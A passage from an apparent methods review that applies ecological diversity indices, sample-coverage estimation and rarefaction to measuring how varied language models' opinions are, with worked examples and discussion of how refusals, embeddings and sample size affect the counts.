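In *Exact sequence variants should replace operational taxonomic units in marker-gene data analysis*, Callahan, McMurdie and Holmes (2017) argued for dropping such clusters. Clusters built from the data are defined only within that dataset, so researchers can't look for the same cluster in another study. Matching sequences to a reference database solves this problem but misses any sequence the database lacks. Once software has removed the reading errors, an exact DNA sequence means the same thing in every study.

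Schloss (2021), in *Amplicon Sequence Variants Artificially Split Bacterial Genomes into Separate Clusters*, replied that one bacterium often carries several slightly different copies of the gene. *E. coli* typically has seven copies in about five versions. Schloss also compared the genomes of two *Staphylococcus* species, which count as ten units when grouped by exact variants but as one under the 97% threshold.

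Both of Callahan and colleagues' objections apply to language models. If a researcher clusters each model's answers separately, one model's clusters will not match another's, so it is better to pool all the answers before clustering. A fixed list of views is comparable across studies but misses any view not on it. Their proposed solution, using exact sequences, does not work for language models, because the closest equivalent is the exact wording of an answer, and one view can be worded in thousands of ways.

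Cholet, Lisik and colleagues (2022), in *Ecological Observations Based on Functional Gene Sequencing*, compared microbes from the ridges and troughs of a French mudflat. For one gene, grouping sequences at a 97% similarity threshold gave 103 units, while counting exact variants gave 7,414. The ridges were more diverse by richness, Shannon and Simpson with the threshold, but the troughs were more diverse by all three with exact variants. The exact method also kept about twice as many of the raw sequences, so the difference in units may not fully explain the reversal.

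Other comparisons are more reassuring. Chiarello, McCauley and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the biases*, ranked 217 samples from American rivers with both methods. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.80 for richness and 0.95 for the Shannon measure, where 1 means identical order. It was lower, 0.62, for an index that relies heavily on the rarest types to estimate how many types the sample missed. Moving the threshold from 97% to 99% made little difference. Glassman and Martiny (2018), in *Broadscale Ecological Patterns Are Robust to Use of Exact Sequence Variants*, likewise found no major differences between the methods in ecological outcomes for bacteria and fungi. A researcher who is unsure of the categories therefore has some reason to prefer order 1 to a plain count.

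Ecologists have not agreed on a threshold. Cholet and colleagues found thresholds from 82% to 97% in earlier work on the genes they studied, often without a clear rationale, and called for standard methods. *Pruning the Tree* suggests adjusting the threshold to the data and the purpose of the study. Schloss considers any threshold a working definition that need not have a basis in biological theory. A count of units is hard to interpret unless the researcher states the threshold and the reason for it. Preferably, the researcher also shows the results at several thresholds.

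Some research on language models includes checks of this kind. *Clash of Languages* (2026) located the neutral point of political debates in different languages using three embedding models and three scoring methods, and the rankings all correlated at 0.81 or higher. But a neutral point is a position on an axis, which is probably more stable than a count of categories. Nobody seems to have tested a diversity index for opinions as thoroughly as Chiarello and colleagues tested theirs.

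### Refusals, hedges and answers that give both sides

Some answers do not fit any list of views. Suppose 40 of a model's answers support expanding car-free streets, 40 support current access and 20 are refusals. If the researcher drops the refusals, the effective number is 2 at every order. If the researcher counts refusal as a view, the effective number rises to 2.87 at order 1 and 2.78 at order 2, so the refusals make the model appear more diverse.

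Dropping refusals can distort the shares too. *Clash of Languages* asked 11 models to write for, against or neutrally on political topics. They refused the "against" side 2.86 times as often as the "for" side, so the remaining answers leaned towards "for". Dropping whole models is no safer, because a model's refusal rate can depend on the prompt. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of the questions in a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 83.6%. On Swiss referendums, Gemini refused 98% of the questions in German when the prompt was brief, but 13% when the prompt gave the full context.

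Scoring a refusal as neutral is a different kind of mistake, because declining to answer doesn't indicate a middle position. *Think Again!* (2025) places refusals off the line from disagreement to agreement, at an equal distance from both sides. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the Swedish election, uses five categories of stance, including one for neutral or ambivalent texts, and a sixth category for refusals. Only 0.9% of its 146,350 texts were refusals, so the choice hardly affects its totals.

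Hedged answers are hard to categorize because someone has to decide when a hedge becomes a refusal. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) counted refusals by Chinese-developed models in two ways. The models refused requests about China more often than comparable requests, by 18.4 percentage points when only open refusals counted and by 32.3 points when partial, hedged help counted as well. The gap for requests connected with collective action hardly changed between the two counts.

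Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, counts an answer that takes no position as a refusal. By this definition, Google's Gemma refused every kind of user on abortion, so excluding refusals would leave no views to count. Claude answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, so excluding its refusals would leave mostly answers to that group.

The largest effect on the count may come from how answers that present several views are categorized. Such answers are common. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), current models volunteered opposing perspectives or caveats in 27% to 42% of cases when the user had asked for one side only. Automatic labels are least reliable for these answers. Nie and colleagues found that models often misjudged the overall stance of a text that concedes a point before arguing against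 it.

Even if every reply is labeled correctly, the count depends on how the categories are defined. A model might set out all three of Wu and Bodhwani's positions on car-free streets in each of 100 replies. If "balanced" is a category, every reply falls into it and the effective number is 1, the lowest possible. The effective number is 3 if each mention of a position is counted separately, because the three positions then have equal shares. The second count suits Overton pluralism, while the first is more relevant to distributional pluralism because the model never takes a side.

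## Taking account of how similar views are

When a researcher splits model B's answers favouring current access into two views, the model's effective number of views at order 1 rises from 2 to 2.83. The rise is that large because Hill numbers treat any two views as having nothing in common. But the answers about deliveries and those about residents who cannot walk far both oppose the plan, so most people would say the split adds much less than a whole new view.

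Rao's quadratic entropy, the Leinster–Cobbold index and the Vendi score all take account of how similar views are. Each needs a number for how similar each pair of views or answers is, and that number can affect the result as much as the choice of index.

### Rao's quadratic entropy

The simplest of the three is named after the statistician C. R. Rao. It is the average distance between two answers picked at random:

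$$Q = \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$$

$Q$ is calculated from the shares and a table of distances $d_{ij}$, which run from 0 for identical views to 1 for views with nothing in common. If every pair of different views is at distance 1, $Q$ equals the Gini–Simpson index. For model B after the split, with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, $Q$ is then 0.625. If the two halves are 0.2 apart and the other distances stay at 1, $Q$ is 0.525, close to the 0.5 it was before the split.

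Language researchers often report the mean pairwise distance, which is almost the same as $Q$ but treats every answer as a separate view and leaves out each answer's comparison with itself. As with Gini–Simpson, the effective number is $1/(1-Q)$, which is 2.11 in the example.

### The Leinster–Cobbold index

Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold published a more general index in the journal *Ecology* in 2012. It uses a similarity matrix $Z$, in which $Z_{ij}$ is 1 for identical views and 0 for views with nothing in common. The first step is to calculate how ordinary each view is:

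$$(Zp)_i = \sum_j Z_{ij}\,p_j$$

This is the average similarity between view $i$ and an answer picked at random. If different views have no similarity, it is just the share $p_i$. The second step is to put it into the formula for Hill numbers:

$$D_q^Z = \left(\sum_i p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

A Hill number is an average of the rarities $1/p_i$, and the Leinster–Cobbold index is the same kind of average of $1/(Zp)_i$, so a view counts as rare only if answers like it are rare too. At order 1, the average is again the geometric mean. The index is still an effective number, but it counts views that are completely dissimilar as well as equally common. Leinster and Meckes (2015) point out in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* that at order 2 the index is a rescaled version of Rao's quadratic entropy.

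If the two halves in the split example have a similarity of 0.8, each has an ordinariness of $0.25 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.45$. The view in favour of expansion has an ordinariness of 0.5, since it resembles nothing else. At order 1 the index is $0.5^{-0.5} \times 0.45^{-0.5} = 2.11$.

| Similarity of the two halves | $q = 0$ | $q = 1$ | $q = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.83 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 2.31 | 2.29 |
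| 0.8 | 2.11 | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When the halves are identical, the index correctly returns to 2, because the split only changed the labels. This is an advantage over Hill numbers, since a researcher who divides a view too finely distorts the index only slightly, provided that the matrix records how close the pieces are.

Accounting for similarity can also change which model ranks higher. At order 1, model A scored 2.18 and model B scored 2. If "expand broadly" and "expand with exemptions" have a similarity of 0.8 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0, model A drops to 1.84. Model B stays at 2 because its two views are not alike.

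Taking account of similarity changed which model ranked as most diverse in a study of real AI models, though the models produced pictures instead of opinions. Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026), in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, asked OpenAI's image models for a picture of Vienna 30 times each and noted the main landmark in each picture. They based the similarity of two landmarks on the number of links between them in Wikidata, an open database of facts. Two palaces, for instance, scored 0.33, and a cathedral and an opera house scored 0.20. By Hill numbers, DALL·E 2, the oldest model, was the most diverse at orders above about 1. By the Leinster–Cobbold index, GPT Image 1.5, the newest, was the most diverse at orders above about 1.5. The samples were small, however, and the researchers could identify a landmark in only about 20 of DALL·E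 2's 30 pictures.

Taking similarity into account also lowered the scores. The highest Hill number was 6, while no model reached 3.5 on the Leinster–Cobbold index. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are considerably less diverse than Hill numbers suggest, but much of the drop comes from how they measured similarity. No two landmarks had a similarity below 0.20, so six equally common landmarks would score only 3 even if every pair were at that minimum.

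### The Vendi score

The Vendi score starts from individual answers, so it needs neither a list of views nor their shares. Its input is a table of the similarities between every two of the $N$ answers, with 1s on the diagonal. The researcher divides every entry by $N$ and calculates the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. Roughly speaking, these describe how much of the variation lies along each of several independent directions. They add up to 1, as shares do, and the Vendi score is the Hill number calculated from them:

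$$VS_q = \left(\sum_i \lambda_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The original Vendi score was the order 1 version, $e^{-\sum \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i}$. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extended it to the other orders. They proved that if any two answers are either identical or completely dissimilar, the nonzero eigenvalues are the shares of the different answers, so the Vendi score is an ordinary Hill number.

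Pasarkar and Dieng say a great advantage of the score is that it works without categories. The Leinster–Cobbold index can also work without them if each answer is treated as a separate view with a share of $1/N$. Leinster recommends the same approach for microbes, since it lets biologists work directly from DNA sequences without clustering them first.

With the same input, though, the two indices can give different results. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and their similarity is 0.6. Each answer has an ordinariness of $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$, so the Leinster–Cobbold index is $1/0.8 = 1.25$ at every order. The Vendi score is calculated from the eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2, which are unequal, so it changes with the order.

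| Order $q$ | Leinster–Cobbold | Vendi |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.47 |
| ∞ | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The reason is easiest to see at order 2, where the Leinster–Cobbold index is 1 divided by the average similarity of two random answers, while the Vendi score is 1 divided by the average *squared* similarity. Squaring turns 0.6 into 0.36, so the Vendi score counts partly similar answers as more distinct. It also rises more when one view is needlessly split in two. When the two halves of model B's view have a similarity of 0.8, the Vendi score at order 1 is 2.35, compared with 2.11 for the Leinster–Cobbold index.

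In other cases the Vendi score detects a difference that the other two indices miss. Imagine two sets of four answers. The first contains two pairs of identical answers, and the pairs have nothing in common. In the second, any two different answers have a similarity of one third. The average similarity is the same in both sets, so Rao's quadratic entropy is 0.5 for each, and the Leinster–Cobbold index is 2 for each at every order. At order 1 the Vendi score is 2 for the first set and 3.46 for the second. Of the three indices, only the Vendi score here distinguishes a model that repeats two stock answers from one that gives four loosely related ones. This is an example of Pasarkar and Dieng's more general complaint that average similarity can overlook how much the members of a group vary.

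The order matters as much here as it does for Hill numbers. In one of their tests, the Vendi score at order 1 was only about 3 for a collection of coloured shapes with four classes, some of them rare. They recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for judging the variety of generated images, and order infinity for detecting duplicates. Order 0 is little use for free text because it counts the nonzero eigenvalues, and any small difference in wording can add one.

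The score also requires a table of similarities with no negative eigenvalues, and a table filled in by hand or by a language model may have some. The time to compute the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the number of answers, so Pasarkar and Dieng suggest using a subset for very large collections. The score cannot exceed the number of answers, which makes samples of different sizes hard to compare.

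### How distance can reward polarisation

Many surveys record opinions on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A natural distance between two answers is the number of steps between them divided by 4, so the two ends are at distance 1. Suppose one model gives each of the five answers equally often, and another answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half.

| Index | Half at each end | Even spread |
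|---|---|---|
| Hill number, any order | 2 | 5 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Leinster–Cobbold, $q = 2$, similarity = 1 − distance | 2 | 1.67 |
| Leinster–Cobbold, $q = 2$, similarity = $e^{-\text{steps}}$ | 1.96 | 2.78 |

If similarity is ignored, the evenly spread model is two and a half times as diverse as the polarised one. The polarised model is more diverse by Rao's quadratic entropy, because two answers drawn from it at random are further apart on average. The Leinster–Cobbold index also ranks the polarised model higher, at every order, when similarity is defined as 1 minus the distance.

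The last row of the table shows that this result depends on how distance is converted into similarity. Leinster and Meckes give $e^{-d}$ as a standard way to turn a distance $d$ into a similarity. If $d$ is the number of steps, neighbouring answers have a similarity of 0.37, and the even spread scores higher again. Both conversions keep the five answers in the same order, and both seem reasonable. They differ in how quickly similarity falls as opinions move apart, which a survey scale doesn't measure.

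Whether the polarised model deserves the higher score depends on what the score is for. If the concern is that a model never gives opposing answers to a contested question, a model that gives both extremes is somewhat reassuring. It does poorly on Overton pluralism, because it never expresses the moderate positions that many people hold. A researcher who reports only the mean pairwise distance could easily mistake such a model for one that covers the whole range of views.

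### The most diverse set of shares

Different orders can rank the same two models differently, but Leinster and Meckes proved that at least one set of shares gives the highest possible Leinster–Cobbold index at every order. This holds for any fixed list of views and any symmetric similarity matrix. The highest value is also the same at every order, and any set of shares that is best at one order above 0 is best at all of them.

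If no views are similar, diversity is highest when all have equal shares. If some views resemble each other, the most diverse mixture gives those views smaller shares. In one published example, a pond has one species of newt and two similar species of frog, and the most diverse mixture is 47.8% newts and 26.1% of each frog. For the five views about car-free streets, with a similarity of 0.8 between the two kinds of expansion and none elsewhere, the most diverse mixture gives those two views 13.5% each and the other three 24.3% each. The maximum diversity is then 4.11, compared with 5 if no views were similar.

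The most diverse mixture may even leave some views out. Leinster and Meckes give the example of a forest with one species of oak and ten of pine, all equally common. Adding an eleventh pine species makes the forest even more dominated by pines, so its diversity should fall. If the similarity is 0.8 between any two pine species and 0 between the oak and any pine, the index at order 2 drops from 1.46 to 1.44. Removing a species can therefore raise diversity. They argue that anyone who finds this unacceptable must think the differences between species matter a great deal, and should choose lower similarities to reflect that.

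On the five-point scale, when distance is proportional to the number of steps, the average distance is highest when half the answers are at each end. The polarised model therefore has the highest possible diversity at order 2 and, by the theorem, at every other order. A researcher who dislikes this outcome would need a different similarity matrix, because changing $q$ does not alter it.

The theorem does not specify how to choose the similarity matrix. It identifies the top of the ranking, but real models will nearly always fall below the top, where their ranking can change with the order. The theorem also requires the matrix to be symmetric. This rules out a table of how strongly answers imply each other, since one answer can imply another without being implied by it. Leinster and Meckes give a small asymmetric example in which the maximum differs between orders.

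The theorem also does not show that maximum diversity is desirable. A model that recommended reopening streets to cars in 24.3% of its answers would score well even if nobody in the city held that opinion.

### Do embeddings capture similarity of opinion?

Most studies of language models compute similarities from text embeddings, usually as cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. This takes little computation and needs no judges, but its accuracy depends on the embeddings, which may place opposing answers on the same topic close together.

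Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) provide useful evidence in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, although they did not set out to test embeddings. They studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model, and drew 16 answers to each prompt. They measured the mean distance between the answers' embeddings and used a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers contradict or imply each other. Some of their prompts came from PRISM, a dataset they used to test whether a model imposes a single perspective on contested topics.

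On PRISM, the version trained to reason before it answers had 78% less embedding diversity than the base model. Yet its answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, according to the classifier. A researcher with only the embeddings would have concluded that the model had nearly stopped varying its views. For the version trained to answer directly, both embedding diversity and the contradiction score fell.

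This is consistent with the worry that embeddings miss disagreement, but doesn't establish it. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions came from real differences in stance or from incoherence. The classifier may also pick up differences unrelated to opinion. For every model, it found net contradictions among the stories written for a creative writing task, presumably because their plots differed. A cleaner test would take pairs of answers on one topic that people have labelled as agreeing or opposed, and check whether the opposed pairs are further apart in embedding space.

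The study also shows how much the choice of index affects the apparent size of a change, even with the same answers and embedding model. Averaged over 15 tasks, the mean distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the reasoning version, a drop of 63%. The Vendi score, which the study calculated from the same embeddings, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, or 47%. Converting the mean distances to effective numbers gives roughly 1.4 and 1.1, a drop of about a fifth.

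### Changing the embedding model

An obvious check is to repeat the calculation with other embedding models. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used five embedding models to compute Vendi scores for six ways of generating scientific ideas, some of which had several copies of a model debate each other. Each score covered a set of five outputs. The rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.93 between their main embedding model and the other four. Their own method, which gives each copy a different style of thinking, ranked first with all five.

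The scores themselves were much less stable. That method's outputs scored 3.04 with one embedding model and 1.86 with another, which would suggest about three distinct ideas in the first case and fewer than two in the second. A Vendi score therefore means little unless the researcher names the embedding model. Comparing methods is safer, at least for creative tasks.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked the score against human judgment. For 40 prompts, annotators compared a set of five outputs from the new method with a set from ordinary debate and picked the more diverse one. Their choices matched the Vendi score's ranking 88% of the time, only slightly above the rate expected by chance. Annotators chose the new method on 35 prompts and the Vendi score was higher for it on 38, so independent choices made at those rates would match about 84% of the time. These figures imply that the Vendi score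 matched the annotators on only one of the five prompts where they preferred ordinary debate. The study supports the overall result that the new method is more diverse, but provides little evidence about whether the score works on individual prompts.

Another problem is that diversity scores can cluster near their minimum. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much 38 models differ from each other and gave every possible group of five a Vendi score, which could range from 1 to 5. When they built the similarities from embeddings, nearly all of the 501,942 groups scored within a few hundredths of 1. The 200th most diverse group scored only 1.02 to 1.03, depending on which of three embedding models they used.

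The scores are all close to 1 because of how Tieman and Markou built the similarity matrix, and they warn against concluding that any five language models amount to one. They described each model by its distances to all 38 models and compared those descriptions. When all models are about equally far apart, the descriptions look alike, so the score is close to 1 however distinct the models are. The typical distance between two models was about 0.31. If they had used 1 minus the distance as the similarity, five models at that distance from each other would have scored about 2.5. Tieman and Markou therefore used the scores only to rank groups.

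Their study also has a result that changed with the embedding model. They asked whether models whose answers differ more in meaning are less likely to make the same mistakes. With the smallest of the three embedding models, the most similar and the most different pairs shared mistakes at practically the same rate. With the other two, the rate was clearly lower for the most different pairs. Rankings that are stable in one study may therefore not be stable in another, and neither of these studies measured opinions.

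### Similarities from other sources

None of the three indices requires embeddings. Leinster and Meckes describe a much cruder method from biology, in which two species have a similarity of 0.8 if they are in the same genus, 0.5 if they are only in the same family, and 0 otherwise. A hierarchy of values, such as the ones Kim and colleagues built from Schwartz's theory and others, could provide similarities in the same way. The numbers would be arbitrary, but readers could see and object to them, which is hardly possible with an embedding. Using a hierarchy also guarantees that the most diverse mixture is unique and includes every view.

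A hierarchy of values still doesn't show which side an answer takes. A researcher could measure this by asking people, or a language model, to rate how far two answers agree. People may disagree about these ratings too. A city planner may see "expand broadly" and "expand with exemptions" as nearly the same policy, while a resident who depends on a car may care only about the exemptions.

When nobody can agree on a similarity value, a researcher can work out how much the result depends on it. At order 1, model A ranks above model B if the similarity between those two views is below about 0.21. At higher similarities, model B ranks first. Readers who think the two kinds of expansion share at least a quarter of their content can therefore conclude that model B is more diverse, without agreeing on an exact number.

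## How many answers are enough, and how to compare unequal samples

The figures for models A and B come from 100 answers each. A view that a model expresses in 1% of its answers has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of that size. A researcher needs about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing such a view at least once, and about 3,000 for a view expressed in 0.1% of answers.

### Why equal numbers are not enough

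Drawing the same number of answers from every model still favours the less diverse model, because fewer of its views usually remain to be found. Suppose the shares given earlier are the two models' true shares, and a researcher draws only ten answers from each. The average results are as follows.

| Order $q$ | A, ten answers | A, true value | B, ten answers | B, true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
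| 0 | 2.61 | 5 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 2.18 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.54 | 1.82 | 2 |

Ten answers nearly always include both of model B's views but miss more than half of model A's four rare ones. At order 1, model B therefore scores higher even though model A is more diverse.

Model A's score is too low by 48% at order 0, 19% at order 1 and 5% at order 2. Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014), in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, describe how the bias from small samples generally shrinks as the order rises. Missing a view lowers richness (order 0) by one however rare the view is, but a view with a 5% share adds only 0.0025 to the sum of squares used at order 2.

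Order 2 also has a simple correction, which is to leave out comparisons of an answer with itself. The fraction of the remaining pairs that agree is an unbiased estimate of $\sum p_i^2$. *Ecological Diversity* recommends indices that have an estimator of this kind.

The correction matters when there are many types and few observations. *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) studied 73 websites that students had built with AI tools, each for a different business. The effective number of business types was 21.6 at order 2, and the designs had an order 2 Vendi score of 12.0. Leaving out self-comparisons raises these figures to about 30 and 14. The published figures are correct for those 73 sites, but if the sites were a random sample from a wider pool, the figures would underestimate the pool's diversity.

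### Estimating what a sample missed

A researcher can estimate what share of a model's output expresses views that a sample missed, even though nobody can count those views. Alan Turing worked out the method while deciphering German messages in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good later published it.

Let $f_1$ be the number of views that appear exactly once among $n$ answers. If we pick one of the answers at random, the chance that none of the others expresses the same view is $f_1/n$. The chance that a further answer will express a new view is therefore about $f_1/n$. Sample coverage, the estimated share of the model's output distribution that belongs to views already seen, is about $1 - f_1/n$.

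Strictly, this reasoning applies to a sample of $n-1$ answers, and one more answer leaves slightly less unseen. Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, corrected for the difference with another of Turing's results, that a view seen once has a typical share of about $2f_2/(nf_1)$. Their estimator is

$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{(n-1)\,f_1^2}{n\,\bigl(2f_2 + (n-1)f_1\bigr)}$$

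Suppose 100 answers contain 30 views, of which ten appear once and five appear twice. The fraction is 9,900/100,000, or 0.099, so coverage is 0.901. About 90% of the answers the model would give express views the researcher has already seen.

The same counts give a rough estimate of how many views make up the other 10%. By Turing's result, the views seen once have a typical share of $2 \times 5/(100 \times 10)$, or 1%. If the unseen views are as common as these, there are about ten of them. This calculation is the Chao1 formula, which adds $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ to the number of views observed and here gives a total of 40. Chao1 is a lower bound because unseen views are usually rarer than those seen once, so it would take more than ten of them to make up 10% of the output.

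Chao, Colwell and colleagues (2009), in *Sufficient sampling for asymptotic minimum species richness estimators*, worked out how much more sampling is needed to find the missing types. In this example, a researcher would need about 90 more answers to find 36 of the 40 views, or about 475 more to find all 40. In the seven published surveys they examined, finding every estimated species would have required additional sampling equal to a median of 2.23 times the original effort, compared with 0.80 times for finding 90% of them.

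There is no matching upper bound. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) found that the same sample is consistent with many different assumptions about the unseen part of a community. Even if the unseen types make up a tiny share of the community, there could be an enormous number of them. This is a serious problem for language models, because they give some probability to almost any text. Unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely wording, a model's true richness may be close to the number of views that anyone could put into words. Coverage avoids the problem because the very rare views make up almost none of the output.

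### Equal size or equal coverage

Rarefaction means cutting samples down to a common size, or to a common sample coverage, before comparing them. In Chao and Jost's beetle data, cutting to a common size changes which forest appears richer in species. Collectors caught 976 beetles of 140 species in a young tropical forest, and 237 beetles of 112 species in an old one. A sample of 237 beetles from the young forest would contain only about 70 species, so the old forest has 1.60 times as many at that sample size.

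Even this understates the difference. The 237 beetles covered an estimated 65% of the old forest's beetle population, but the same number would cover 85% of the young forest's. About 56 beetles would cover 65% of the young forest's population, and they would belong to about 31 species. At equal coverage, the old forest has 3.58 times as many species.

Comparing samples at equal coverage also preserves the replication principle, as Chao and colleagues proved in 2014. Suppose one model expresses ten equally common views and another expresses twenty. Ten answers would contain an average of 6.5 different views from the first model and 8.0 from the second, a ratio of only 1.2. But ten answers from the first model cover 65% of its output, and the second model needs about twenty answers to reach the same coverage. Those twenty would contain about 13 different views, and comparing 13 with 6.5 gives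 the correct ratio of 2.

The drawback is that all the samples have to be compared at the coverage of the least complete one. If that coverage is only 50%, the comparison leaves out most of every model's rarer views, which may be what the researcher wanted to know about.

### The dispute over rarefying

Microbiologists have argued for more than a decade about whether to cut samples down to the same size at all. In *Waste not, want not* (2014), McMurdie and Holmes called the practice inadmissible, arguing that it throws away valid data, and recommended statistical models that allow for unequal sample sizes. In their simulations, cutting samples down made it harder to sort them into the correct groups.

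Schloss (2023) repeated and extended McMurdie and Holmes's simulations and reached the opposite conclusion. McMurdie and Holmes had drawn a single random subsample from each sample, whereas rarefaction averages the result over many subsamples. They had also removed 15% of the samples from the rarefied data but not from the data for the other methods.

In *Rarefaction is currently the best approach to control for uneven sequencing effort*, Schloss (2024) ran tests based on 12 real data sets, from soil to the human gut. Simulated communities with identical diversity appeared to differ in richness when their sample sizes differed, and only rarefaction reliably removed this effect. The effect was weaker for Shannon diversity and absent for the inverse Simpson index, as the theory predicts. *Rarefaction is better than robust Aitchison PCA* (Schloss 2026) again favoured rarefaction over newer alternatives.

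Schloss makes a good case for rarefying when calculating diversity indices, although Schloss wrote all three replies. McMurdie and Holmes were largely concerned with finding which microbes are more common in one group than another, and their objection that rarefying wastes data is stronger for that task. The 2024 tests mostly compared identical communities, for which samples of equal size also have equal coverage. They do not show that rarefying to equal size measures real differences accurately, and the beetle data suggest that it can understate them.

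### Counting 70 million claims

Wright and colleagues applied coverage-based rarefaction to 27 language models from four families, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT. They ran each model with and without retrieval, in which a program finds relevant passages from web pages and adds them to the prompt. They sorted the 70 million claims in the responses into clusters and estimated each sample's coverage with Chao and Jost's formula. For each topic, they then cut every model's sample down to the lowest coverage that any model had reached and calculated the Hill number of order 1.

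Variety grew over time in every model family except Qwen, with the largest jumps for Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 scored highest, with an average of 2,621 effective claims per topic. The Google search results scored 3,110, about 19% more. The web pages had much lower coverage than the models' responses, so the gap should be wider at equal coverage. But web pages have many authors, who may word the same fact differently, and if the clustering missed more of these matches than it did in the models' responses, the search score is too high. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

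Retrieval raised the average score by about 70%, from 940 to 1,596. It helped more for countries whose topics had more varied search results (a correlation of 0.73).

Larger models scored lower. Without retrieval, small models scored about 1,130, medium-sized ones about 910 and large ones about 720. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more, so their answers vary less when different prompts ask about the same topic. Small models may also score higher because they make more mistakes, since the index counts false claims the same as true ones.

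They also scored the same responses by the average similarity of their embeddings, as the "Artificial Hivemind" study had done. By this measure, the effects of retrieval and size disappeared, and so did most of the rise over time. The sentence "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added had a similarity of 0.94.

These results all concern claims about the world, so they do not show that the range of values has grown. A model could make thousands of different claims about nuclear weapons and still take the same side every time.

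### How well the method transfers

The formulas assume that each observation is an independent random draw from an unchanging population. Separate answers to one fixed prompt meet this assumption better than animals in a forest do, as long as the developer does not change the model during sampling.

Claims, however, are not independent, because each response contributes about 40 of them. If an essay mentions deliveries to shops in both its introduction and its conclusion, the claim counts as seen twice although only one response made it, and the sample looks more complete than it is. Ecologists have the same problem with insects caught in one trap. Chao and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that the traps are the independent units, and gave versions of their formulas that use the number of traps in which each species occurs. A researcher could likewise count the responses that contain each claim.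 Wright and colleagues counted individual claims, and it is unclear how much this affected their results. Chao and colleagues found that the clumping of trees in a Panamanian forest did little harm to their estimates.

Sorting errors are probably a bigger problem. If a clustering algorithm counts a reworded answer as a new view, that view appears only once, and these formulas depend heavily on views that appear once. In the example with 100 answers, if four of the ten views seen once are rewordings of common views, the correct coverage is 0.94 instead of 0.90, and the estimated number of unseen views falls from about ten to fewer than four.

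Errors in reading DNA have the same effect on counts of microbes. In *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, Chiu and Chao replace the observed number of types seen once with an estimate, which removes much of the bias. Someone with 100 answers can reread the ten doubtful ones, but that is impossible with 70 million claims, and Wright and colleagues' judge found that the clustering had wrongly left out nearly 14% of the claims it checked.

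Other algorithms cause the opposite problem. The study of climate solutions at King's College London used a minimum cluster size of 50 terms, so no cluster could contain just one or two. Researchers cannot estimate coverage without clusters that small.

Ecologists often can't return to a site, but a researcher with access to the models can keep drawing answers from each one until all the samples reach the same coverage, say 95%. The samples can then be compared directly, without cutting any of them down. Sorting the extra answers may be harder than generating them. Wright and colleagues needed about 744 million entailment checks, which they ran with a small, older model. They estimated that using GPT-5 would have cost about $44,640.

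### Vendi scores and bootstrapping

The Vendi score also rises with the number of answers. Suppose any two different answers from a model have a similarity of 0.3. At order 2, the score is 3.7 for five answers and 9.2 for fifty, and it approaches 11.1 as the sample grows. The earlier scores for sets of five scientific ideas therefore cannot be compared with those for sets of sixteen answers.

Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, proved that the expected logarithm of the order 1 score increases with sample size. For three collections of photographs, the score was still rising at 20,000 images, about the most for which they could calculate it exactly. Ordinary entropy is also biased, but the size of its bias is easier to estimate. With $S$ views and a large sample of $n$ answers, entropy is too low by about $(S-1)/(2n)$. For model A and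 100 answers, that is 0.02, which makes the effective number about 2% too low.

Researchers can't rarefy to equal coverage with the Vendi score, because coverage is estimated from how many views appear once or twice, and the score doesn't use categories that would allow such a count. They can at least use the same number of answers for every model and plot how the score changes as that number grows. At order 2, they can also leave out comparisons of an answer with itself, as with the Gini–Simpson index.

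Bootstrapping, a common way to calculate a margin of error, makes the bias worse. The researcher draws many new samples of 100 from the original 100 answers, with replacement, and measures how much the index varies among them. These new samples can never contain a view that the original missed, and each view seen once has a 37% chance of being left out of any given one. In the example with 30 views, a new sample loses about four on average, so the whole margin of error for richness may lie below the number of views the researcher saw.

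Chao and colleagues' 2014 method corrects for this by adding the estimated number of unseen species before resampling. Wright and colleagues avoided the problem by resampling whole topics instead of claims. For a single prompt, the simplest solution is to draw several new sets of 100 answers from the model and measure how much the index varies between them. This gives a realistic margin of error for samples of that size, but the index will still be too low.

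## How wording, answer format and language change the result

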